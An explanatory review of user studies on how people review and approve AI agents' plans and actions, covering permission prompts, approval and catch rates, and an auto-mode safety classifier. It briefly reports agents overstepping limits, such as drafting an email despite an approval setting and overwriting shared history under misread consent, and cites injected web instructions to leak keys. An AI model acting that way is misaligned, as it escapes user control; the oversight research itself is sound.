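# How people review, edit and approve the plans and actions of AI agents: findings from user studies

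## What do people review, and how is their reviewing measured?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a command line. An agent can buy the wrong ticket, send an email or delete files before anyone has checked what it is doing, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer. Many developers therefore build in a step where a person must review and approve the agent's plans or actions, and researchers have begun to study what people do at that step.

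Depending on the product, a person may review a plan, a single action, or the finished work. Magentic-UI, a research prototype for web agents from Microsoft Research, lets people review all three in one interface. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain the design with a hypothetical employee who wants to book a shuttle to work for the next day.

### Booking a shuttle

The employee types the request. Before anything happens on the web, a lead program called the Orchestrator checks whether the request is clear enough to plan from. If it isn't, the Orchestrator sends the employee a clarifying question. Otherwise it writes a plan as a list of steps in plain English. Each step has a title, details and the name of the sub-agent that will carry it out, such as the one that operates the browser or the one that writes code.

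The plan appears in an editor, where the employee can rewrite, add, delete or reorder steps, ask for a new plan, or type a comment and let the Orchestrator revise the plan. In the example, the employee enters the correct booking link and specifies the pick-up spot. Execution starts only when the employee presses the Accept button or types "accept". In co-planning, as here, the person and the agent agree on a step-by-step plan before the agent acts. Magentic-UI is also a plan-then-execute design, meaning that the agent writes the whole plan before carrying it out step by step.

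A plan of this kind is short and fairly loose. When Mozannar and colleagues ran the system without a user on three standard sets of test tasks, the median plan had two steps and the longest had nine. They also often saw the agent do more within a step than the step's description implied. A user who presses Accept therefore approves an outline that leaves most of the individual clicks undecided.

While the agent works, the employee can watch its browser live, next to a progress bar and a trace that records its steps, reasons and screenshots. Pressing Pause stops the agent. Clicking into the browser also stops it and immediately gives the employee control. The employee picks a different seat and hands the browser back. Stepping in like this to steer the agent or take over from it is called co-tasking. The agent can also ask for help, for instance when a website shows a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant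 to keep programs out). If it needs a new plan partway through, the employee has to approve that plan too. At payment, the agent asks the employee to enter the card details and approve the purchase.

At the end, the system gives a text answer and any files it has made. To check that it booked the right shuttle, the employee goes back through the trace or asks a follow-up question. People who review an agent's work have often just come back from another task. The employee here may have been busy elsewhere while the system worked. A second session is summarising research papers, and a red marker shows which session is waiting for input.

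### Which actions reach the person

In an action approval, Magentic-UI pauses before a particular action until the person allows or refuses it. Asking about every click would make the agent useless, so a two-stage filter called ActionGuard determines when an approval is necessary.

In the first stage, the system's developer labels each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so it goes ahead. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user gets a message with two possible answers, approve or disapprove. Clicking a button is maybe irreversible, because a click can open a menu or spend money.

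Only the "maybe" actions go on to the second stage, where a language model assesses the proposed action using the session history. Under its instructions, a person should decide if the action has consequences for the user's safety or security, makes changes that are hard to undo, affects data or privacy, or affects other people. For example, submitting a form, sending an email or making a purchase needs approval, but typing a harmless search query does not. Doubtful cases also go to the user. The model may output only YES or NO.

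In the shuttle example, the agent can scroll through the timetable freely. The language model checks both the click on a seat and the click on the booking button, because both are clicks. According to the examples in its instructions, the model should allow a click that only moves around the page and hold back one that completes a purchase.

A developer and a language model have already decided what the human reviewer will see. If the model returns NO for a harmful click, the person never gets the chance to refuse it, and no study of answers to prompts will count it as a human miss. A test of the system can also be mistaken for a test of its reviewers. Mozannar and colleagues put the system through 24 hostile scenarios, including web pages with planted instructions to leak the user's private keys. None of the attacks succeeded under the default settings, and in most scenarios the agent stopped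 and waited for approval. This is good evidence that approval requests reach the user, but the tests did not measure how people respond to them.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents ask more often and about smaller things. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on a developer's own computer. In Manual mode, it stops and shows a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to the *permission modes* page of its documentation.

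Anthropic gives the example of a prompt for the command "npm test", which runs a project's automatic tests. The prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", above the command and four options below it: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. The second option saves a rule that lets such commands run without a prompt in later sessions on the same project. One keystroke can therefore approve a single action or an unknown number of future ones. A "no" normally ends the agent's turn, but if the user adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and keeps working. Commands that only read, such as "ls", which lists files, mostly run without a prompt.

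Many of the commands that do trigger a prompt are harmless, as "npm test" usually is. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a developer faces dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Claude Code also lets users review plans. In plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal without editing the source code. The user can then approve the proposal, approve it but keep the right to check each edit, or tell the agent to keep planning. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor.

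Most new users no longer start in manual mode. Unless a setting or an organisation's configuration prevents it, current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, where a language-model classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Figures on manual prompts from before and after this change may therefore describe rather different groups of users.

For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems in which individual users can influence an agent's permissions, and walked through five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves. Only 3 of the 21 proposals rely on the user to judge actions as they come up, compared with 4 of the 5 commercial agents. Five of the proposals and four of the commercial agents offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" or "never". The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, where they found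 no way to set permissions for the remote browser.

Michael and Roesner's counts leave out systems that ask the user only after automatically detecting a violation, so more than three of the proposals may prompt the user at some point. The counts also exclude plan review, and Claude Code is not one of the five products. Michael and Roesner found the proposals by following citations from influential papers, so the selection is representative at best. Still, the gap between research and products is wide. Academics mostly try to avoid asking the user for approval, while companies mostly ask for it, though not as reliably as their menus suggest. Michael and Roesner repeatedly saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval" for drafts.

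### Catch rate, false alarm and approval rate

People who review a plan, an action or a result have to tell the good ones from the bad ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, therefore treats monitoring as a signal detection task, an idea from the psychology of perception. In this framework, the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong and may miss them because the interface presents them badly, there is too little time, or the overseer lacks attention, motivation or training.

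Reviewing can be measured by three rates. The catch rate is the share of faulty plans, harmful actions or wrong results that the person rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the person rejects. The approval rate is the share of all requests, sound or faulty, that the person approves. Calculating the first two requires knowing which items were bad. The approval rate requires only a count of clicks, which makes it easy for companies to publish and easy to misread.

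Suppose an agent sends 1,000 permission prompts and 10 of them are for harmful actions. One reviewer reads carefully and refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless ones that looked suspicious. Another reviewer refuses 30 at random without reading any.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions refused, of 10 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Harmless actions refused, of 990 | 20 | 29.7 |
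| Catch rate | 100% | 3% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 3% |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The approval rates are identical. Yet the careful reviewer stops everything, while the random one has roughly a three in four chance of letting all ten harmful actions through. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful,

approval rate = 1 − [*p* × catch rate + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate].

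When *p* is small, the second term inside the brackets dominates, and the approval rate gives almost no information about the catch rate. A perfect reviewer in this example would approve 99% of the prompts. Reviewers should have a high approval rate when most requests are fine, so a high rate is not by itself evidence that people have stopped reading.

The catch rate can also mislead on its own, since anyone can reach 100% by refusing everything. A higher catch rate usually comes with more false alarms, for both people and machines. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports its classifier's false-negative rate, the fraction of dangerous actions it lets through (one minus the catch rate), and its false-positive rate, the fraction of benign actions it blocks (the false-alarm rate). A quick first check with instructions to err towards blocking caught about 93% of 52 dangerous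 actions from real sessions, but blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding a second, more careful check of the flagged actions reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.4% and the catch rate to 83%. Anyone comparing human reviewers with each other, or with a classifier, needs both rates.

Reviewing is harder to measure when users can edit a plan than when they can only answer yes or no. A user who edits a plan has neither approved nor rejected the original, and may change a seat preference but leave a serious mistake in place. Researchers have to decide whether any edit counts as catching the mistake, or only one that removes it. People may also edit a plan that has no mistakes, to suit their tastes.

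### Four kinds of evidence

Usage data are records of what people did in a deployed product. They are by far the largest source of evidence, and they come from users working on their own projects, with their own files at risk. Anthropic reports, for example, that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Usage data seldom show which requests should have been refused, so they give an approval rate but no catch rate. Rejections are also ambiguous. The alternative to approving a plan in Claude Code is "No, keep planning", so the rejected plans presumably include many where the user only wanted a small change. Users also switch off prompts that bore them, so those prompts are missing from the data.

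In a planted-error study, researchers insert a known fault and record whether the person rejects it. In the largest such study covered here, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals.

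Researchers can calculate a catch rate directly from this design, but only for people with nothing of their own to lose and commands that are plainly dangerous. People may catch subtler dangers less often. Each tester contributes a single yes or no, so researchers can compare groups but cannot tell a consistently careful person from a lucky one. The false-alarm rate is unknown unless they also report how often people refused the ordinary prompts. Anthropic used the study to argue for its own auto mode.

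In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking as they use a system. Mozannar and colleagues held hour-long sessions with 12 people who knew AI agents but had never used Magentic-UI. The participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a spreadsheet, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. One participant noticed that the agent had returned only five of six recipes and let it pass as "probably good enough". The comment shows that the participant saw the fault and didn't mind it, whereas someone who saw only a log of the accepted result would probably have assumed inattention.

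Twelve people are too few to yield a useful percentage, however. If each of them met one fault, a single extra catch would raise the rate by eight points. Talking about their work may also make people more attentive than usual. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes hour-long sessions with Magentic-UI and twelve employees of a large technology firm, again with three tasks. These may well be the same sessions, so counting them as two independent studies would be unwise. The paper does add that the researchers checked every result by hand and, where a participant had changed the plan, adjusted their standard of correctness to fit. This let them tell sound results from faulty ones without planting faults.

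Interviews ask people for their reasons and preferences. Mozannar and colleagues had participants fill in questionnaires after the tasks and then discuss the experience. Half of the twelve thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, which they saw as low risk, and several wanted to approve payments. One felt confident leaving tasks to run in the background because many safeguards seemed to be in place. Answers like these can help a designer decide when an agent should ask for approval. They are weak evidence of what the same people would do after dozens of prompts in an afternoon, because none of them had used the system for more than an hour.

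## Do people find the faults in a plan before it runs?

In the main experiment on this question, people let through most of the mistakes in an agent's plans, even though a mistake should be easiest to stop before the agent has done anything. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, showed 248 online participants an agent's plans for six everyday tasks. Three of the plans had known flaws, and participants distrusted those no more often than the three correct ones.

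### Six tasks and three flawed plans

The participants came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies. They earned £8.10 an hour, plus five pence for every high-quality plan and every correct result. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, inside a simulation, so it made no real payments or bookings.

He and colleagues varied whether participants were given the agent's plan to edit before it ran, and whether the agent waited for their approval at each step. This gave four groups: 63 people neither edited nor approved anything, 64 only approved steps, 61 only edited plans, and 60 did both. Everyone did all six tasks, in random order.

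Each plan had numbered main steps with sub-steps below them. During execution, the agent turned each main step into exactly one action, such as buying a currency or booking a repair. The flaws were all mismatches between the plan and this way of executing it.

In the currency task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan puts both trades under one main step, so the agent buys the euros and never sells the dollars. A participant can repair the plan by splitting the step in two. In the credit card task, the user gives only the last five digits of the card, and the plan has no step for looking up the full number. The plan for a television repair ends with a step for notifying the user, but the agent has no action for that. In He and colleagues' example run, the agent books the repair a second time instead.

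Someone who checks only whether these plans make sense will find little wrong with them. In the repair task, the user asks for the reservation number, so a step that sends it looks sensible. To see the flaw, participants had to know how the agent turns steps into actions. A tutorial covered the plan format, but the results reflect both how well people had learned an unfamiliar system and how carefully they read.

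The study is close to a planted-error study, except that He and colleagues chose tasks for which the agent's plan already had faults instead of inserting them. They knew in advance what a correct plan and a correct result looked like.

### Who distrusted the flawed plans

Participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted that executing the plan would give a correct outcome. He and colleagues also rated each plan from 1, for a plan that does not cover the task, to 5, for one that covers everything in the necessary detail. They combined the two into a score for calibrated trust, which means trusting what is correct and distrusting what is not:

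calibrated trust = [trusts the plan, and its rating is 5] + [distrusts the plan, and its rating is below 5].

Each bracket counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if false, so a person scores either 1 or 0 on each plan. In the two groups without editing, everyone saw the same plan for a given task. The currency plan had a rating of 2, so the left-hand bracket is 0 for everybody and the average score is the share of people who distrusted the plan. For a plan rated 5, the average is the share who trusted it.

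The table turns the scores of these two groups into shares of people who distrusted each plan.

| Task | Plan | Distrusted it (agent ran alone) | Distrusted it (person approved steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange currency | flawed | 11% | 20% |
| 2. Pay off credit card | flawed | 21% | 11% |
| 3. Book television repair | flawed | 10% | 3% |
| 4. Set alarms | correct | 6% | 3% |
| 5. Book flights | correct | 13% | 16% |
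| 6. Plan a trip to Japan | correct | 19% | 19% |

Between 3% and 21% of participants distrusted the flawed plans. This is the closest measure of how often people caught the faults, although distrusting a plan did not stop it from running. Between 81% and 97% trusted the correct plans, but that does not by itself show good judgement, because someone who trusted every plan would score 100% on this measure.

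The published percentages work out to 48 distrustful answers out of 381 for the flawed plans and the same number for the correct plans. People therefore distrusted flawed plans no more often than correct ones (13% in both cases), so their distrust was no better than chance at identifying the flawed plans.

All three flawed plans belonged to tasks that people in a small pilot had rated as riskier. Participants who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less, so the choice of tasks should, if anything, have helped them notice the faults. People who knew language models or automatic assistants well trusted the agent more, but their trust in its plans was not visibly better calibrated.

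One could object that He and colleagues scored trust against their own ratings of the plans but asked participants about outcomes. The ratings and outcomes often disagree. The credit card plan, rated "flawed", led to a correct result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so a participant who trusted it was usually right about what would happen. The plan for Japan, rated "correct", led to a correct result in only 6% of these runs.

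Participants do only slightly better at spotting faults when their answers are scored by whether the plan worked. The currency and Japan plans almost always failed when the agent ran alone, and 17% of the answers about them were distrustful, compared with 12% for the credit card, alarm and flight plans, which mostly worked. Participants could hardly have foreseen the problem with the Japan plan, because it arose after planning.

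He and colleagues suspect that the plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. Some comments fit this explanation. One participant, who found planning hard, wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". But every plan in the study had the same clear structure, so the experiment cannot show that the structure made people trust the plans.

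### What editing did

Participants with editing tools could rewrite, add, delete or split steps, and open a list of the actions available to the agent. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times.

The next table gives the average plan rating without editing and in the two editing groups, and the share of correct results in all four groups.

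| Task | Rating, unedited | Rating, with editing | Correct: neither | Correct: approved steps | Correct: edited plan | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| 3. Repair | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
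| 5. Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6. Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 and 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing clearly improved only the currency plan, and the gain was small. The average rating rose by three or four tenths of a point, about what one would expect if one person in nine repaired the plan completely and the others left the fault in place. The share of correct results is consistent with that estimate.

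Editing made no significant difference to the credit card plan and made the repair plan worse. It also lowered the average rating of all three correct plans. Editing did the most damage in the alarm task, where the user wants an alarm at 7:30 on weekdays, except on Thursday, when it should ring at 8 pm. The agent's plan was correct. When people could edit it, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% if the agent then ran alone, and from 89% to 82% if the person also approved the steps.

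It is not clear why people changed a plan that worked. The first step of the alarm plan is headed "Set the alarm for every day", but the line below it says Monday to Friday, which may have led careful readers to edit the plan. The bonus for high-quality plans and the row of editing buttons may also have made participants think they were expected to make changes.

In the study by He and colleagues, editing did not significantly improve people's calibration for any of the six plans, and it worsened calibration for the alarm task. In that task, people either trusted plans that they had damaged or doubted plans that were still sound, and the published averages do not distinguish between the two. The researchers had expected editing to improve calibration by making people think critically, as debugging does for programmers.

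The average shares of correct results in the bottom row do not differ significantly. The group that did both has the highest, at 56%, but the fully automatic agent reached 54%. In a separate analysis of the execution stage, He and colleagues left out the plans that editing had made worse, and the figure for the group that did both rose to 58%. That comparison is useful for studying step approval, but it would be misleading as a measure of plan editing because it removes the harm that editing did. The main analysis also slightly favors editing, because He and colleagues excluded four participants who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

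### Why approving steps helped with the trip to Japan

The Japan task is the only one in which approving steps significantly improved the results. The user lists the sights to see, wants to visit the deer park in Nara on 4 October, and sets a limit on hotel prices. In the plan, the agent draws up itineraries, asks the user to select one, and then books hotels. Nothing in the plan is wrong, but when the agent ran alone, it selected an itinerary itself, usually one that did not match the request, and then booked hotels for it.

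No one could have found that fault by reading the plan, because the agent had not yet chosen the route. With step approval, a card showed participants the agent's next action, including the route number, before the agent took it. They could let the agent proceed, send feedback, or specify a different action. The share of correct results rose from 3–6% to 22–23%. Most participants still got a wrong result, since they had to compare the route with the request to notice the fault.

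In the currency task, approving steps did not help. The agent asked for approval of the actions it proposed, and it never proposed selling the dollars. Participants could reject a wrong action but were not prompted about a missing one. Anyone who noticed the omission at this stage could not go back and add a step.

The missing trade was much easier to see after the run, when participants said whether they trusted the execution to give a correct outcome. No unedited currency plan led to a correct result, so the calibrated trust score again equals the share of participants who were distrustful. Among those who only watched, 11% had distrusted the plan and 48% distrusted the execution. Among those who approved the steps, the figures were 20% and 44%. The fault is apparently easier to spot in a list of completed actions with one trade than in a plan that mentions both. About half of the participants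 still trusted the execution, and people who check finished work can also miss a wrong answer when the steps behind it look reasonable.

Across all six tasks, approving steps did not make people better at judging the outcome. Calibrated trust in the execution was between 0.64 and 0.66 in every group.

Even with perfect plan review, this agent would have failed many times. Of 717 plans that had the top rating when execution began, 235 still led to a wrong result. In about half of these failures, the agent chose the right type of action but got a detail wrong, and in nearly all the others it failed to produce a valid action.

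Being more involved took participants more effort and left them less confident. On a standard workload questionnaire, editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while approving steps affected effort and how well people thought they had performed. The group that did both took longer than the expected thirty minutes, so He and colleagues paid them for ten more. People who edited plans were less confident in the plans, and people who approved steps were less confident in the execution. Calibration did not improve, although some loss of confidence in the flawed plans would have been useful.

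One participant suggested working in a loop of planning, testing the plan, looking at what happens, and planning again. The experiment did not allow this because participants could not change the plan once execution had started.

### Editing a plan to suit oneself

The tasks in He and colleagues' study had one correct result, and none of the participants wanted the euros or the television repair for themselves. Real users also have preferences, which were the main reason people edited plans in Magentic-UI, Microsoft's prototype for web agents.

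In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, the 12 participants often changed the agent's plan before accepting it. Seven did so mostly to add their own preferences. Several found it easy to put a plan into words, and one found editing the agent's plan easier than writing one from scratch. The researchers had suggested that planning together would help users correct the agent's plans. For example, a user who asks for a laptop charger may know that only the manufacturer's own shop sells the right one, so the agent's plan to search Amazon, though sensible, would need correcting.

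The 12 participants showed few signs of checking plans for errors. One said they were "quite lenient on the plans" because, as a first-time user, they did not know exactly how the system worked. Participants in the currency task had the same difficulty. Five people complained that the plans were wordy and packed several ideas into one step. The flaw in the currency plan was also a crowded step. In Magentic-UI, a crowded step makes the plan harder to check, though it does not necessarily cause the agent to skip anything.

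Ten of the 12 participants changed part of the plan while the agent was running, with mixed success. Three were disappointed that the agent did not adopt their changes. One said it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". When the agent ignores an edit, the user wrongly believes the problem is fixed, and a study that only counts edits will miss this.

In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) studied researchers who worked with an agent to plan how to investigate questions from their own projects. Cocoa is a document editor in which the agent proposes a plan as an editable list. The user can rewrite the steps, assign each one to the agent or to themselves, and run them one at a time or all together. After any step, the user can correct its output and change the rest of the plan before continuing. The agent ran on GPT-4o and could search and summarise scientific papers.

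Feng and colleagues ran a laboratory study with sixteen doctoral students and postdocs in computer science and related fields. Each participant spent about 25 minutes with Cocoa and about as long with a chatbot that used the same agent, then rated both on five-point scales. The order was balanced across participants. The median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for the chatbot, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than the chatbot. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly, and the median rating for the usefulness of the results was 3.5 for both.

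The researchers using Cocoa edited 28 of 86 steps (33%), reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted 4. Feng and colleagues did not grade the plans or plant faults in them, so their results don't show how many of the unedited steps were wrong, or whether the edits improved the others.

People in the study often revised a plan after seeing the output of an earlier step. One researcher reran a paper search to cover the publications they preferred, then changed the later steps. Another read the agent's summaries and added a step asking what to do next. Two checked and corrected the list of papers before letting the agent use it. Some preferred to let the agent run straight through, since they could go back and rerun a step.

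Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week in their own work. In the lab, most had given nearly every step to the agent, partly because they were curious about what it could do and partly because time was short. During the week they kept more steps for themselves, especially close reading, experiments, and decisions about the project's direction. One researcher often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation, explaining that nobody had done this before, "so I don't trust the agent". People can act on their distrust by taking over a step, which wouldn't show up in a count of approved and rejected plans.

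We can't tell how common this is from seven volunteers who had already tried the system. In the laboratory comparison, the chatbot offered neither editable plans nor step-by-step execution, so the higher ratings for steering could come from either feature, or from the ability to correct outputs directly.

### What a rejected plan means

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. That is a reasonable reading, since users who reject so many plans are not approving them by reflex. However, Anthropic does not give reasons for the rejections or estimate how many of the plans had faults.

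Many of the rejections are probably requests for a revision, which the company encourages. In its course material on plan mode, Anthropic tells engineers to ask, before approving a plan, what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which options Claude decided against. They should then revise the plan until an engineer who has never seen the conversation could carry out the change from the plan alone.

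Anyone who follows this advice will send back sound first drafts. If users eventually approve some version of every plan, a rejection rate of 39% means 64 rejected drafts for every 100 approved ones. Engineers who asked for exactly one revision of every plan would have a rejection rate of 50%, even if no draft contained an error.

Like an approval rate, the 39% figure is also consistent with users catching very different shares of the faulty plans. If one plan in ten is faulty, users could reach 39% by rejecting every faulty plan and 32% of the sound ones. They could also reach it by rejecting 39% of each, in which case they would be no better at telling faulty plans from sound ones than the participants in the Prolific study.

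Developers may do better than that because they know their own code and what they wanted from the agent, and they bear the consequences of a bad plan. Many probably also chose plan mode because they intended to read the plan.

### Would a stronger agent change the result?

GPT-3.5 Turbo makes far more planning errors than its successors. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), three OpenAI models each wrote 200 plans for tasks such as multi-step arithmetic and looking up and combining information. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software could not read. GPT-4o-mini wrote 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini wrote 5. The tasks were more technical than booking a flight, and GPT-5-mini is no longer a leading model, but errors clearly fell with each newer model.

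This affects some of He and colleagues' results more than others. The share of correct results depended heavily on the agent. A current agent would probably not skip a trade because the plan lists two trades under one heading, and it would have a better chance of choosing the right route through Japan. The success rates in the table above should therefore not serve as estimates for today's products.

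The agent had much less effect on how people read the plans. Participants without editing tools judged six fixed texts, and a better model would write texts at least as plausible. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a reader who missed the fault in the currency plan would have found it if a stronger model had written the plan. A stronger model's remaining faults may well be harder to see, though none of these studies tested that.

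When faults are rarer, reviewers who distrust plans indiscriminately also reject more sound plans for each faulty one they catch. If 25 of 1,000 plans are faulty, the proportion for GPT-5-mini, reviewers who distrust one plan in eight regardless of quality would reject about 3 faulty plans and about 120 sound ones. Editing has the same problem, because most of the plans that people change will already have been correct. However, a stronger agent might notice a harmful edit and query it, whereas the agent in the experiment simply turned the edited steps into actions.

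Some mistakes happen because the agent lacks information, however well it plans. When one Magentic-UI participant asked for the price of visits to the Seattle Aquarium, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state. A better model could have asked where they lived, but it could not have worked that out from the request. The participant knew the answer immediately, although they would have needed to understand the software to fix a badly linked step in a plan.

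## How often do people stop a harmful action they are asked to approve?

In the largest planted-error study of permission prompts, people stopped only about one in seven clearly dangerous commands, even though a permission prompt should be easier to judge than a plan. The prompt shows one specific action just before it happens, so nobody has to guess how the agent will interpret a step. Anthropic, which ran the study, found that its auto mode classifier stopped almost nine in ten of the same commands.

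### One dangerous command per session

Each of the 1,053 testers saw one planted dangerous command, which 143 (13.6%) refused and 910 approved. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused less often when the command came late in a session, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic calls the testers "paid developers" in a chart caption, so most of them could presumably read a shell command. Anthropic has not published how experienced they were or how many different dangerous commands it used.

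It did publish how often the testers and the classifier disagreed. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers can be worked out by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

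If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's decisions, testers would have refused the same share of commands in both columns. For the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, that would be

116 × 143 / 1,053 ≈ 16 refusals.

They refused 6. In percentages, testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked and 5% of those it let through. If the 1,053 decisions were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The most likely explanation is that some commands look harmless to both people and the classifier. But if Anthropic used only a few commands, the classifier's misses may all come from one or two of them, and the pattern might not hold for others.

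### Adding a person to the classifier

On these figures, if a person reviewed everything the classifier allows, the two together would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, the total would be about 953, or 90.5%, so the overlap in mistakes lowers the total by about one percentage point. The person adds little mainly because the testers refused few commands of any kind.

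Far fewer dangerous commands are stopped if the person reviews only what the classifier blocks and can overrule it. The testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. If their answers had been final, only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have been stopped, about the same as with no classifier.

Claude Code similarly returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. People who see a prompt after a run of blocks may well read it more closely than the testers did, because the testers had no sign that anything was wrong. People who get two prompts a day may also read them more closely than people who get fifty in an afternoon. Anthropic tested neither situation, so the calculation applies only to people working through an ordinary stream of prompts.

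### What the approvals mean

Some testers may have read the dangerous command, found it odd, and approved it because they assumed it could do no harm in a test environment. Anthropic reports no follow-up questions that would distinguish these testers from those who never read the command. Developers have more to lose on their own projects, which could make them more careful, but they also know those projects well, which could make them less watchful. It is therefore hard to say how much the 13.6% figure would change.

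Anthropic reported the study in a product post for auto mode and had also written the rules that the classifier applies. The planted commands may have been the kind that the classifier was built to stop.

In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions from employees' sessions, the classifier missed 17%, compared with 11% in the tester study. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, it might treat a request for Claude to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

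Users have an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant. People in the tester study had little chance to use that knowledge, since the planted command was plainly dangerous whatever they had asked for. Some of the 52 real actions were in the set because an employee had refused them. In the same post, Anthropic said that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action manually. In the later post, Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers depend on).

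There are few outside checks. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic reported. The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. He also noted that the classifier had let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to hostile instructions hidden in web pages and files.

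### The missing false alarms

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, which is the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse, they were more than four times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. If they refused 14%, they could not tell the two apart. Anthropic also does not report the classifier's false-alarm rate in the same sessions.

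In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers approved or denied an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action refused 54 of 120 harmful requests and 10 of 120 harmless ones.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew that they were looking for them. The author collected some 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays and cautions that this was a game and no academic study.

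| | Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | one prompt per session | 14% | not published |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| scalex.dev's game | about 34% | about 66% | 45% for one routine clean-up command |

The players recognised most of the dangerous commands. They missed 12% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the machine, and 35% of those in a group that included reading stored passwords and keys. When the only evidence of danger was in the log above the prompt, they missed about half. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers who saw the conventional prompt refused nearly half of the harmful requests, even though it didn't show the user's original instructions or the agent's earlier steps, which were often needed to see the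 problem.

Anthropic's testers faced commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous and refused far fewer than the players did. The groups differed in many ways, so their rates are not directly comparable, but a lack of knowledge probably explains little of the difference. The players expected threats, and the testers had no particular reason to.

Players who expected threats also blocked many safe commands. About 35% of them caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. 7% approved everything. A developer who behaved like the average player would stop far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did, but would also block safe ones, such as deleting old build files, many times a day.

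### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

The first scale measured how severe the harm was. A 0 meant something fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file; a 7 meant damage like deleting rows from a production database; and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

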